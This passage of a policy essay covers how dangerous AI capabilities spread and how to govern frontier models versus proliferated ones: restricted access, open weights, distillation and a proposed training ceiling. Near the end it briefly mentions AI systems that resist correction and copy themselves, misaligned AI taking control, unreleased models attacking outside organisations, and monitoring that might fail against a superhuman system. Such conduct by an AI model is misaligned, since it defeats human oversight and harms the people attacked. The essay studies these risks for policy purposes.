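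Ee and Kraprayoon support restricted access as a way to gain time, but object that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for reaching the defenders who most need help. They want governments to decide who should get help first, pay for tools that work in a hospital or water plant, and send engineers to install them. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. One of its teams is building digital copies of hospital systems to test patches without endangering patients.

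Restricted access also makes a company's claims harder to check. Schneier objects that Anthropic asked the public to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic has reason to keep some details secret, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It partly addresses the objection with a public ledger, which contains a digital fingerprint of each flaw's details. When Anthropic later reveals the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. But outsiders can't learn anything from the fingerprints about flaws that are still secret, and VulnCheck found discrepancies in Anthropic's published figures.

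Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, bringing together companies and public institutions, might eventually be best placed to do this work. Under the programme it launched in October, Anthropic still decides which defenders qualify.

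## What falls between frontier oversight and proliferation management?

Frontier oversight works best when a dangerous ability first appears in a model that a known company trained in a very large run. Preparation for proliferation works best when defenders have some time between that first appearance and others getting the same ability. Several developments break one or both conditions. For example, users can make an existing model more capable without any training, and a company can publish a powerful model's weights on the day it announces the model.

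Kembery (2024) made an early list of such developments in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation. He argued that AI regulation mostly assumed "Big Compute", meaning powerful models that are expensive, closed and trained in a few conspicuous data centres. He grouped the departures from this picture under the acronym SHADOW: *small* models, *hidden* models that regulators don't know about, *augmented* models that users have improved, *decentralised* processes that use many scattered computers, and *open-weight* models. Augmentation has become much more important since he finished the dissertation in July 2024, two months before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model.

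### Models that gain ability after training

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use *non-model gains* to mean improvements that do not come from a better underlying model, and they describe three kinds.

An *inference gain* comes from giving a model more compute each time someone uses it. The model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and combine the best parts. With one such method, a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (word fragments).

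A *systems gain* comes from the software around the model, often called a scaffold, which may give it tools, detailed instructions or other copies of itself. Google's Big Sleep, a language model connected to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such system to discover a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for a spying campaign. Scaffolds cost little compared with training, and anyone can copy a published design. Kembery calls techniques like these "capability keys" and cites a 2023 estimate that they can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost.

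An *asset gain* comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as secret records of software flaws or unpublished data on pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as using 1,000 times more pre-training compute would. But few actors hold such assets, and most that do are governments.

These gains are a problem for frontier oversight because developers do most of their safety testing before release, with the scaffolds and computing budget the testers have. A model can pass these tests and become dangerous months later because someone writes better software for it. Defenders may then have no time to prepare, since many people can already use the model. The developer of a closed model can still add safeguards or cut off users, but nobody can do this once a model's weights are public.

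Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers estimate what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than look for the absolute limit of its abilities. Developers would repeat the tests as new techniques appeared. Companies that build unusually capable systems on other people's models would share some of the duties, although regulators would struggle to find them among the thousands that build ordinary ones. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if those companies shared the responsibility.

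One objection is that the underlying model still limits what a scaffold or extra compute can achieve. Big Sleep, for instance, used a model at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this but reply that more and more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the best systems still need the best models. Both points can be true. The objection is a good reason to keep watching leading developers, and the reply concerns what Toner calls a fixed-capability target.

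### Longer answers or better models?

Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of inference gains depend on where the extra compute goes. A company can use it to answer customers' questions or, internally, to produce training data for its next model.

Ord cites research suggesting that ten times more compute per answer can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual compute might therefore match one trained with 10^26 to 10^28. In practice, the benefit often levels off after a few tenfold increases, though companies have been raising that limit.

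If a model's performance depends on long answers that use a lot of compute, copies of its weights are less useful to anyone who wants to serve many people. Chips that could run 100 copies of an ordinary model can run only one copy of a model that needs 100 times the compute. This weakens the case for worrying about open or stolen weights, but only for large operations, because someone who wants help with a weapon may need just a few very good answers.

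An appendix to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an earlier version of Ord's paper, contains a formula that shows how cheap this could be. Leaving out constant factors, the compute a model uses over its lifetime is

C ≈ ND + C_post + dNI

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the pre-training data, and C_post is the compute for later training. The model answers d questions with I tokens each. For a model like GPT-4, Ord suggests rough values of 10^12 for N, 10^13 for D and 10^3 for I. With these values, the model would have to answer ten billion questions to use as much compute as pre-training did.

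Someone who downloads the weights pays only for the last term. Answering a hundred questions at a thousand times the usual length would take about 10^20 operations. At the chip prices and speeds that Sastry and colleagues gave, this would cost around $500, or perhaps a few thousand dollars if the chips ran much less efficiently. That cost would hardly deter a small group.

Most of the recent improvement in AI models may well depend on longer reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model it was probably built on. The newer model scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. Ord attributes 28 of those points to longer reasoning, which used up to 30 times as many tokens, and six to better answers at the same length. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on a science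 test and 92% on another mathematics test. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models from one company, and both are now old.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) answers Ord's related claim that high running costs will persist. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a very difficult test. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token was more expensive, but the total cost still fell to a third in eight months. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that costs generally fall five- to tenfold each year. If the tenfold rate continues, a task that costs $50,000 at first could cost $500 two years later.

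The access effect therefore applies to running a model as well as training one. If a capability gain depends on expensive inference, the expense may delay its proliferation by a year or two but is unlikely to prevent it. Epoch AI warns that the trend could slow, and that tests may overstate the abilities of small models that have learned from larger ones.

Inside the laboratory, a company can have a model reason at length, keep the best answers, and train a new model to produce them more directly. It can then repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind did something similar with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. At each stage, a search program explored thousands of possible moves, and AlphaGo Zero's neural network learned to predict which move the search would choose. After 40 days, the network could play at a professional level without any search.

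Ord noted in October 2025 that nobody had yet visibly done this with language models, and that the process might stall quickly. If it works, frontier oversight could miss the result. The compute counts towards the EU's threshold, but Ord says the duties apply only when the developer places a model on the EU market. The law may be less clear, because *Beyond Training* cites a legal analysis in which the AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but adds that the duties for such use remain undeveloped.

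Defenders would also be worse off if a company kept a much better model to itself, because they would not know what to prepare for. Ord wants companies to disclose what their current systems can do and what improvements they plan to make soon. The resident evaluators that Amodei proposes could check such disclosures.

Ord has become less pessimistic about compute thresholds. In early 2025 he wrote that rapid growth in inference would "derail" governance based on them. By October he wrote that it could "potentially undermine" such measures, though this was not necessarily a reason to abandon them. Models with large training budgets benefit from longer reasoning too, so he still expects the most capable models to use a lot of training compute.

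### Near-frontier models with open weights

When a company publishes the weights of a near-frontier model, anyone can download capabilities that took a training run large enough for a government to supervise. After that, no developer has the control needed to respond to a newly discovered danger, even if the regulator had known about the run for months and tested the model.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains why the usual safeguards don't help much. Users can remove them cheaply with further training. Users can also weaken them by accident while adapting a model, and standard tests often fail to detect this. Licences are hard to enforce too. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

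Open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones by about half a year, so defenders have had some warning. Defenders would have no warning if an open-weight model were the first to acquire a dangerous ability. Even half a year is too short to put in place many of the defences discussed in the previous section.

Attackers already use open-weight models. According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, the security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. People called that month "Black October" because so many critical software flaws were disclosed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. However, the number of disclosures does not show how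 many flaws attackers found with open-weight models, or how many defenders found first. Lambert's best guess is that more people were working behind the scenes to patch the internet.

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release advanced models in tiers, making them more open only after there is evidence that the developers can manage the risks. As of July 2025, no common standard existed for this evidence, so one company could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous. The EU's voluntary code of practice covers open-weight models, but it relies mainly on safeguards and documentation before release because these models are so difficult to monitor afterwards.

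Chinese developers, who have published most of the best open-weight models, began to restrict their releases more in late 2026. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models, while Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws before publishing the model in August. GLM-5.3 could still turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

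China's Ministry of Commerce has drafted an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Models it considers "world-leading" could face limits on use abroad. The draft suggests that governments are starting to control models at the point of release. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

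If China adopts the ban and its companies keep their best weights private, defenders elsewhere could gain a lot of time, but they would lose access to those weights. Hugging Face relied on a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the attack on it in July. The British bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

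### Close followers and their teachers

A developer a few months behind the leaders can catch up partly by training on a stronger model's outputs. Microsoft's small Phi models, an early example, learned partly from textbook-style questions written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and matched or beat models with about twice as many parameters. Epoch AI describes a more recent version, in which a leading model writes out its reasoning step by step and a smaller model learns to imitate it. Kembery calls the result a "slipstream effect", because progress by the leaders also helps the followers advance.

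Compute rules don't handle distillation well. The teacher model's training compute doesn't count toward the student's total, so a regulator may see only a modest training run. A rule that covers the biggest spenders may also miss the student's developer, which may be in a country with different rules. Stealing the teacher's weights would be faster still and would require no training run.

Adaptation doesn't fit perfectly either. A well-funded follower may be too close behind the frontier for defenders to rely on having a stronger model, especially if the follower publishes its weights or runs its model for a hostile government.

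Leading developers are in the best position to slow followers down, because followers need the leaders' outputs. Kembery recommends *structured access*, which lets customers use a model through an interface that doesn't reveal enough to reproduce it. A stricter option is to restrict a new model to vetted users. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, it also limited who could collect the model's answers. But most companies earn money by selling answers to as many people as possible, and a customer collecting answers to train another model may look much like one running a busy app.

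It is hard to say how much of followers' capability comes from distilling leaders' models. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their test scores suggest. A follower's model may therefore match a leader's on a published test but fail at a long, unfamiliar task that the leader's model can complete.

### Small models with a narrow purpose

DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold took only about 10^20 operations to train. One H100 could do that in four days, for about $500 at Sastry and colleagues' prices. The 2023 US executive order set a lower threshold for biological models, but even this was a thousand times AlphaFold's training compute.

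Oversight of large training runs can reveal a capability that at first takes a lot of compute to develop, but AlphaFold took little compute from the beginning by the standards of large language models. A biological model of similar size could be dangerous even if overseers had seen no sign of the danger in any large run.

Lowering the threshold enough to include such models would also cover an enormous number of harmless ones. Compute is also a poor measure of what is scarce. Renting an H100 for four days would not have been enough to produce AlphaFold, which also needed the right data and years of expert work. Controlling access to the most dangerous data may be a better approach, since unpublished pathogen data could bring large gains.

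The other main proposal is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy from companies that do this. But biological design tools could make screening less reliable by producing new sequences that are not on any screening list.

So far the danger is mostly projected. AlphaFold shows that an extremely useful biological model can be trained with little compute, but not that such a model would let someone make a weapon. A user would still need to turn a prediction into a working organism in a laboratory.

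### Training spread over many sites

Developers could avoid large data centres by using many small groups of chips, and Kembery describes two ways to do this. A marketplace can pool spare chips from different owners and rent them out, or developers can train parts of a model at separate sites that rarely need to communicate. In a DeepMind experiment with the second method, a system made of 150-million-parameter paths matched a conventional 1.3-billion-parameter model in 45% less time.

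Either method would make large runs harder for governments to find and to stop. A network like DeepMind's could involve 256 sites in several countries with different owners, some of whom might refuse to cooperate.

In 2024 the marketplaces were tiny. Akash, one of the better-known ones, offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. Even if Akash's chips had all been faster H100s, they would have needed more than 12 years to perform 10^25 operations. Start-ups have since trained models with 10 billion parameters or more on chips spread across continents, but these models are still far from the frontier.

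A scattered training run well below the frontier would usually reproduce abilities that leading models already had, so defenders could have begun to prepare. A hidden run that reached a new ability first would be more serious, because nobody would know that the adaptation buffer had started.

Kembery suggests that marketplaces let people rent a small amount of compute anonymously but require a name or a stated purpose above some limit. This would protect students and hobbyists. But customers who value secrecy could move to another marketplace, and he acknowledges that some operators object to such restrictions on principle. He therefore wants research on who uses these services, and why, before governments regulate them.

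### Many copies of a widely available model

Once people can download a dangerous model, controlling compute can't stop someone from running one copy, but it might limit how many copies they run. Sending tailored deceptive messages to millions of people, or searching thousands of networks for flaws, takes far more chips than a single conversation. Goemans and colleagues consider three ways cloud providers could look for such operations: checking customers' identities, scanning a small share of their activity for signs of misuse, and watching for unusual patterns of computation.

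The last method works only if misuse stands out, and it may not. AISI found that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $5.60 per chip per hour, the money for 100,000 attempts would rent about 1,100 H100 chips for a month with GLM-5.2, but only about 30 with DeepSeek. The cheaper model is probably worse at hacking, and prices only roughly indicate chip use. But a customer with 30 chips would attract no attention, and even 1,100 is a tiny fraction of a world total above 15 million.

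Goemans and colleagues think the methods would work better together. If a filter flagged possible misuse just as a customer's computing use rose sharply, the provider might have good reason to inspect a few records, unless it had already verified that the customer did legitimate work of this kind. They are cautious about the whole idea because customers expect privacy, providers would have to coordinate, and confidential work on rented chips might be impossible to inspect without technical advances.

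*Beyond Training* rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI while it is running, and finds that 15 already have some basis in commercial technology. None would be adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are for models run by a commercial provider, so they do not apply to people using open-weight models on their own machines. Customer checks are harder for running models than for training them, because a provider must handle huge numbers of small, often automated requests instead of a few long jobs.

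Cloud monitoring is therefore most useful against a large operation without state backing that needs to rent chips. Adaptation has to cover the rest, and it suits this case better than most because filters for deceptive messages and faster security patches work wherever the attacker runs the model.

### Which gaps are already open?

The table ranks the cases by the strength of current evidence that they weaken oversight or lead to harm, starting with the strongest. Ranking them by how bad the harm could be would probably move biological models much higher.

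| Case | Observed | Projected | SHADOW heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-frontier open weights | Repeated releases; attacks in 14 countries | An open-weight model that is first to a dangerous ability | Open-weight |
| Gains after training | Better test scores; Big Sleep; the Claude Code campaign | Large asset gains; rapid self-improvement inside a laboratory | Augmented, in part |
| Learning from stronger models | Small models that match larger ones on tests | Followers that stay close to the frontier on any task | Augmented |
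| Large-scale use | Low running costs | Cloud providers that can reliably spot misuse | None |
| Small biological models | A very useful model trained with little compute | Use in making a weapon | Small, in part |
| Decentralised training | Models with 10 billion parameters or more | Hidden training at the frontier | Decentralised |

The first two cases rank highest because attackers have already used the capabilities involved. Learning from stronger models is common, but it is uncertain how much it contributes to the followers' progress. For large-scale use, the doubt is about the proposed remedy. The last two cases rest mainly on extrapolation from harmless or much smaller models.

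SHADOW covers these cases fairly well for a list from 2024, though some fit awkwardly. Kembery's section on small models is about language models that become cheaper, whereas the biological tools were cheap from the start. His capability keys are techniques that spread online, almost the opposite of a government's secret data. "Hidden" describes what regulators fail to see and can apply to several other cases, including a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

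SHADOW has no heading for large-scale use because it classifies how people obtain capable models, not how much they use them. This omission matters for compute governance because an attacker who needs thousands of copies still needs chips to run them, even though compute has become a worse indicator of danger for most of the cases in the table.

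## Who rejects the separation, and why?

Two groups of critics object to having one policy for frontier models and another for capabilities that have spread. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, because they doubt anyone could contain it afterwards. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan want society to rely mainly on resilience, even when the danger comes from the newest models.

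### Many chips to train, a few to run

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett, who works at MIRI, starts by noting that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Governments would therefore find it much easier to prevent the training than to contain the finished model.

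Deleting the model would not solve the problem. Developers normally train a large model as many copies on different chips and save intermediate versions. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

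His broad definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" model covers models that can cause a catastrophe directly, models that can substantially help develop such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. A model that automates AI research would therefore count, even if it could not hurt anyone itself. It could discover better algorithms by running, and those algorithms would let developers get around a limit on training.

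Most proposals for managing proliferation start after a dangerous capability has appeared in a leading model. Barnett thinks this is too late for the worst capabilities, and that the only workable way to prevent their spread is to prevent the training run. He would use compute controls to keep everyone from reaching a fixed level of capability, whereas Toner considers such controls suitable mainly for frontier targets.

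### A ceiling on training

Barnett builds on a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes several related proposals that would regulate models above a compute threshold, including one for a global cap.

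The United States and China would lead the agreement and bring in other countries. Its main limits are simple:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

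The ceiling of 10^24 operations is low, at a tenth of the EU's threshold and about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took in 2023. People could still use existing models, including those above the ceiling.

Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speeds Sastry and colleagues gave, the chips could complete a training run of 10^22 operations in 24 days, but a run of 10^24 would take them 6.7 years. A cluster this size, just small enough to escape monitoring, is therefore nearly useless for a forbidden run. But if algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after three years the same chips could train in 90 days a model that would have taken 10^24 operations at the start.

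Scher and colleagues conclude that governments would also have to restrict research on general AI capabilities. They worry about sudden advances as well as steady ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size could weaken the ceiling with little warning.

They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research. Work on specific applications, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

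Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and members might eventually act to disrupt a project heading towards superintelligence. The halt could last for decades. One suggested condition for ending it is years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets during inspections. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers and computing. They say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and propose building up to it in stages.

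Another difficulty is that Barnett would let people run existing models because he assumes that none is catastrophically dangerous. His definition includes models that substantially help to develop dangerous successors, and Amodei says that AI has already begun to speed up its own development. If an existing model meets the definition, governments would have to monitor inference too, which Barnett says may be prohibitively difficult. The 16-chip limit would not help much, because 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each can just hold a terabyte of weights, enough for an unmonitored cluster to run one of the leading open models.

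### Can society adapt to every capability?

Scher and colleagues do not think society can rely on building defences and adapting, as it does with most technologies. They consider it "overwhelmingly likely" that advanced AI will produce at least one technology that is catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. They give biological weapons as a possible example and also mention advanced nanotechnology and new methods of psychological manipulation, though the last two are guesses about what a superintelligence might invent.

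Defences against an engineered pathogen would plausibly all be incomplete, but that isn't enough to justify a decades-long halt. Protective equipment, DNA screening and disease monitoring would each reduce the expected harm, and governments would have to weigh the remaining harm against the drawbacks of a halt. Scher and colleagues themselves think humanity could probably survive even an unprecedented catastrophe caused by misuse. They say their main reason for wanting a halt is the risk of misaligned AI taking control, so their case depends much more on that risk than on the danger of terrorists using open-weight models.

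Barnett asks only that governments keep the ability to impose a halt, whether or not they use it. He lists 15 developments that could take this ability away. He rates four as reversible by governments, such as states refusing inspections, and six as difficult to reverse, including the spread of untraceable chips. He rates the other five as almost impossible to reverse, among them better algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

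For now, he recommends that governments track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, require developers to report on their models' capabilities, and talk to rival states. Much of this overlaps with ordinary frontier oversight. A government that believed in adaptation could accept most of it as insurance, but it might hesitate over his suggestion to limit direct chip sales to small buyers and steer them towards cloud services.

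But these measures might not keep the option open for long. Barnett considers progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse, yet his immediate recommendations do not include restricting research. If that progress continues, someone could train a dangerous model on a small cluster even if governments know where every large one is. He also admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. This is a reason to act early, as he says, but it also means that governments cannot tell how much time these measures give them.

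### Which kind of target is loss of control?

Toner exempts loss of control from her argument for adaptation. This leaves open whether preventing an uncontrollable model is a frontier target or a fixed-capability target.

Loss of control probably begins as a problem for frontier oversight. The first uncontrollable model is likely to come from one of the largest developers, so a government has the best chance of a warning if it watches them. If a leading company builds the model and loses control of it, it hardly matters how quickly smaller companies could have copied it.

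If the leading companies instead recognise the danger and stop, falling costs would still allow more developers to build such a model, as Pilz and colleagues warned. Preventing that becomes a fixed-capability target, meaning that governments would have to keep everyone below the dangerous level until someone learned how to control such models. Even then, every developer able to build one would have to use the method.

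Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. A low ceiling on training would delay others for longer, but not indefinitely. For example, suppose the first uncontrollable model would take 10^27 operations to train. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the training required would fall below the 10^24 ceiling after 6.3 years. With a 16-fold yearly gain, it would take 2.5 years. The slower rate may be more realistic here, because some of the fastest catch-up comes from learning from a larger model, which nobody would have built.

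Loss of control is also harder to defend against than misuse. The developer of a model that is good at hacking can keep it private while defenders use it to find flaws, but an uncontrollable model might be dangerous as soon as its developer runs it. Pilz and colleagues add that such models would be hard to use for defence, and that companies that prioritise safety over new capabilities could lose some of their lead over less careful ones.

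Society may be able to adapt to some kinds of loss of control. Bernardi and colleagues include the loss of control to AI decision-makers among the problems that society could avoid, defend against or remedy. Institutions that gradually hand over decisions may have time to notice and change course. A system that deliberately resists correction and copies itself to other computers is much closer to the danger that worries MIRI. Separating the frontier from proliferation offers little reassurance in that case, because the frontier rule has to work the first time and keep working as costs fall.

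### Resilience at the frontier too

Kapoor and Narayanan object from the opposite direction. In April 2025 they argued that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, and will change society gradually. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepted much of what they said about the economy but was more worried than they were about biological and cyber risks. He thought that treating AI as abnormal could justify "extraordinary" rules, including rules that stop companies from selling dangerous products.

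Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They give three criteria for how extraordinary an intervention is:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate, rather than harm that has occurred. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive alternative exists.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
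- It bypasses normal government procedures, for instance through an emergency declaration or executive order.

An intervention does not have to meet all three criteria, but the more it meets, the stronger its justification should be. Kapoor and Narayanan do not rate the measures below, but their criteria give roughly these results.

| Measure | Anticipated harm | Restricts people who did not cause it | Bypasses normal procedures |
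|---|---|---|---|
| Training reports under the 2023 US executive order | Yes | Yes, lightly | Yes |
| California's rules for frontier developers | Mostly | Yes, lightly | No |
| US export restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 | Yes | Yes, heavily | Largely |
| A worldwide ceiling on training | Yes | Yes, very heavily | No, if legislatures approve it |

A modest duty to send reports meets all three criteria, while a halt to AI progress could meet only two. Counting criteria is therefore a poor way to compare the severity of measures, but a better way to identify what a government should have to justify.

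Kapoor and Narayanan think serious restrictions would also be ineffective. Nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy, constant inspections and sometimes military force, and it worked as well as it did because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, since the basic methods are well known and capable adversaries can match leading models within months. To keep capabilities from spreading, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps access to commercial ones, and license new releases. They ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop.

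This argument is persuasive about models that many developers can already build, but less so about the largest training runs, because those still require enormous numbers of chips from a few manufacturers. Kapoor and Narayanan still support some oversight there, including transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, and they regard voluntary tests before release as a fairly mild intervention. They also call chip export controls modest, though not very useful for stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities.

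### A lesson from older hacking tools

Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual inputs to expose its flaws, as evidence that resilience can work. Fuzzers and similar tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. Governments did not have to restrict who could use the tools.

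The paper doesn't claim that such transitions were painless. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. It predicts that AI will put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and recommends that skilled testers, including some who use AI, look for their weaknesses. It also recommends paying outside experts to report flaws. In biology, it favours DNA screening and tracking dangerous materials.

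However, a fuzzer only finds flaws, while Mythos Preview completed whole simulated attacks. The comparison therefore covers only one step of what recent models can do.

Kapoor and Narayanan's broader theory also creates a problem for their proposal, because it implies that resilience will be slow to build. They argue that AI changes the economy slowly because organisations take time to adopt it, and acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for this. Defenders often have to wait, since a hospital, for example, must find money, train staff and replace old equipment. Even in open-source software, by November 2026 maintainers were known to have patched only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

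That is the strongest reason for temporary restrictions of the kind Anthropic imposed on Mythos. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access may help in the short run, but they say it cannot be the main defence when open-weight models are only months behind. One reader who largely agreed with them suggested in a reply on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that "interim nonproliferation moves" might be necessary quite soon, and pointed to Project Glasswing.

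When a company withholds its own model, the government is not intervening, so most of Kapoor and Narayanan's objections do not apply. But the decision is left to the company. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can write rules, and that the laboratories' decisions about releasing models can directly affect risk. A law passed before the next model appears could set conditions and a time limit for delaying releases. This would meet the objection about bypassing normal procedures, though Kapoor and Narayanan could still ask what would stop governments from repeatedly extending the limit.

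They also explain why resilience has received less attention than it deserves. It requires many agencies and organisations to cooperate and spend money, and the US government has a poor record at this. It is easier to issue an order to a few AI companies. They want to repair the ordinary process of making policy, but this gives a government little help if the next dangerous capability arrives before that process is repaired.

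### Can restrictions make people less safe?

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that restricting open-weight models could reduce safety. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, is concerned with countries that cannot train leading models themselves. He cites a count in which 39 countries host public cloud regions and 30 of those countries offer the GPUs used for AI. China and the United States together have 49 GPU-equipped regions, and the rest of the world has 52.

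Open-weight models let other countries adapt AI to their own needs without sending data abroad. If governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects some users to obtain them through informal channels, and others to depend more on foreign cloud companies or move to providers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of how people use AI.

He supports this with evidence of people evading other restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools that their organisations prohibited. These cases show that some people evade bans, but not that a ban on publishing dangerous weights would increase total risk, because the smuggling concerned hardware and the employees were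 mostly breaking office rules. A restriction could lead some users to hide their activity and still reduce the number of people with a dangerous capability.

Hugging Face's trouble with the safeguards on commercial models after the July attack is more direct evidence that restrictions can hurt defenders. The International Center for Law & Economics similarly warns that relying too heavily on non-proliferation could weaken American security. It thinks the main task is increasingly to protect and monitor the systems people use.

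Gomes also argues that users can remove safety training from closed models, a weakness usually associated with open ones. Researchers did this to an OpenAI model through the company's customisation service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. But a company can still close such a service or block a customer.

Gomes proposes regulating the hardware instead. New AI chips would keep signed records of large training runs and regularly report their compliance with the rules, or lose some of their capability. The most capable models could run only on approved hardware, which would prevent unauthorised copies. This last rule seems hard to apply to open weights, because someone could copy them to older chips that do not enforce it. Gomes accepts that older chips would remain outside the system for years, and that governments could abuse hardware controls. He also accepts that restrictions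 can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. His argument is therefore strongest against restrictions that offer legitimate users nothing in return.

### Disagreements about facts

Much of the dispute depends on how fast AI will improve. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay, predicts that AI will begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. It also argues that the boldest users, rather than cautious institutions, will determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, although hospitals had been slow to adopt specialised AI tools. In an interview with Persuasion, Narayanan himself linked the use of normal policy tools to the speed of the transformation.

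In the original essay, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so faster progress in the laboratory matters less. The July 2026 incident, in which unreleased OpenAI models attacked outside organisations, is evidence against a strong version of this view. It shows that a model can cause harm before its release, though not that AI will soon escape human control altogether.

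The two sides agree more about attack and defence than they appear to. Scher and colleagues accept that defenders might eventually secure all critical computer systems, but expect a period before then when AI can attack those systems. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect a difficult transition. The two sides disagree about how bad the transition will be and whether biology or some unknown technology will be much worse than hacking.

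They disagree more deeply about control. Kapoor and Narayanan expect auditing, monitoring and other ordinary safeguards to keep improving along with AI. The AI Futures Project agrees such methods are valuable for early systems, but doubts they would hold against a system much more intelligent than people. It compares the problem with espionage, where good computer security does not remove the need to know whether an agent is secretly working for the enemy. No existing system is capable enough to test this, and MIRI argues that building one to find out would be reckless.

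### Disagreements about values

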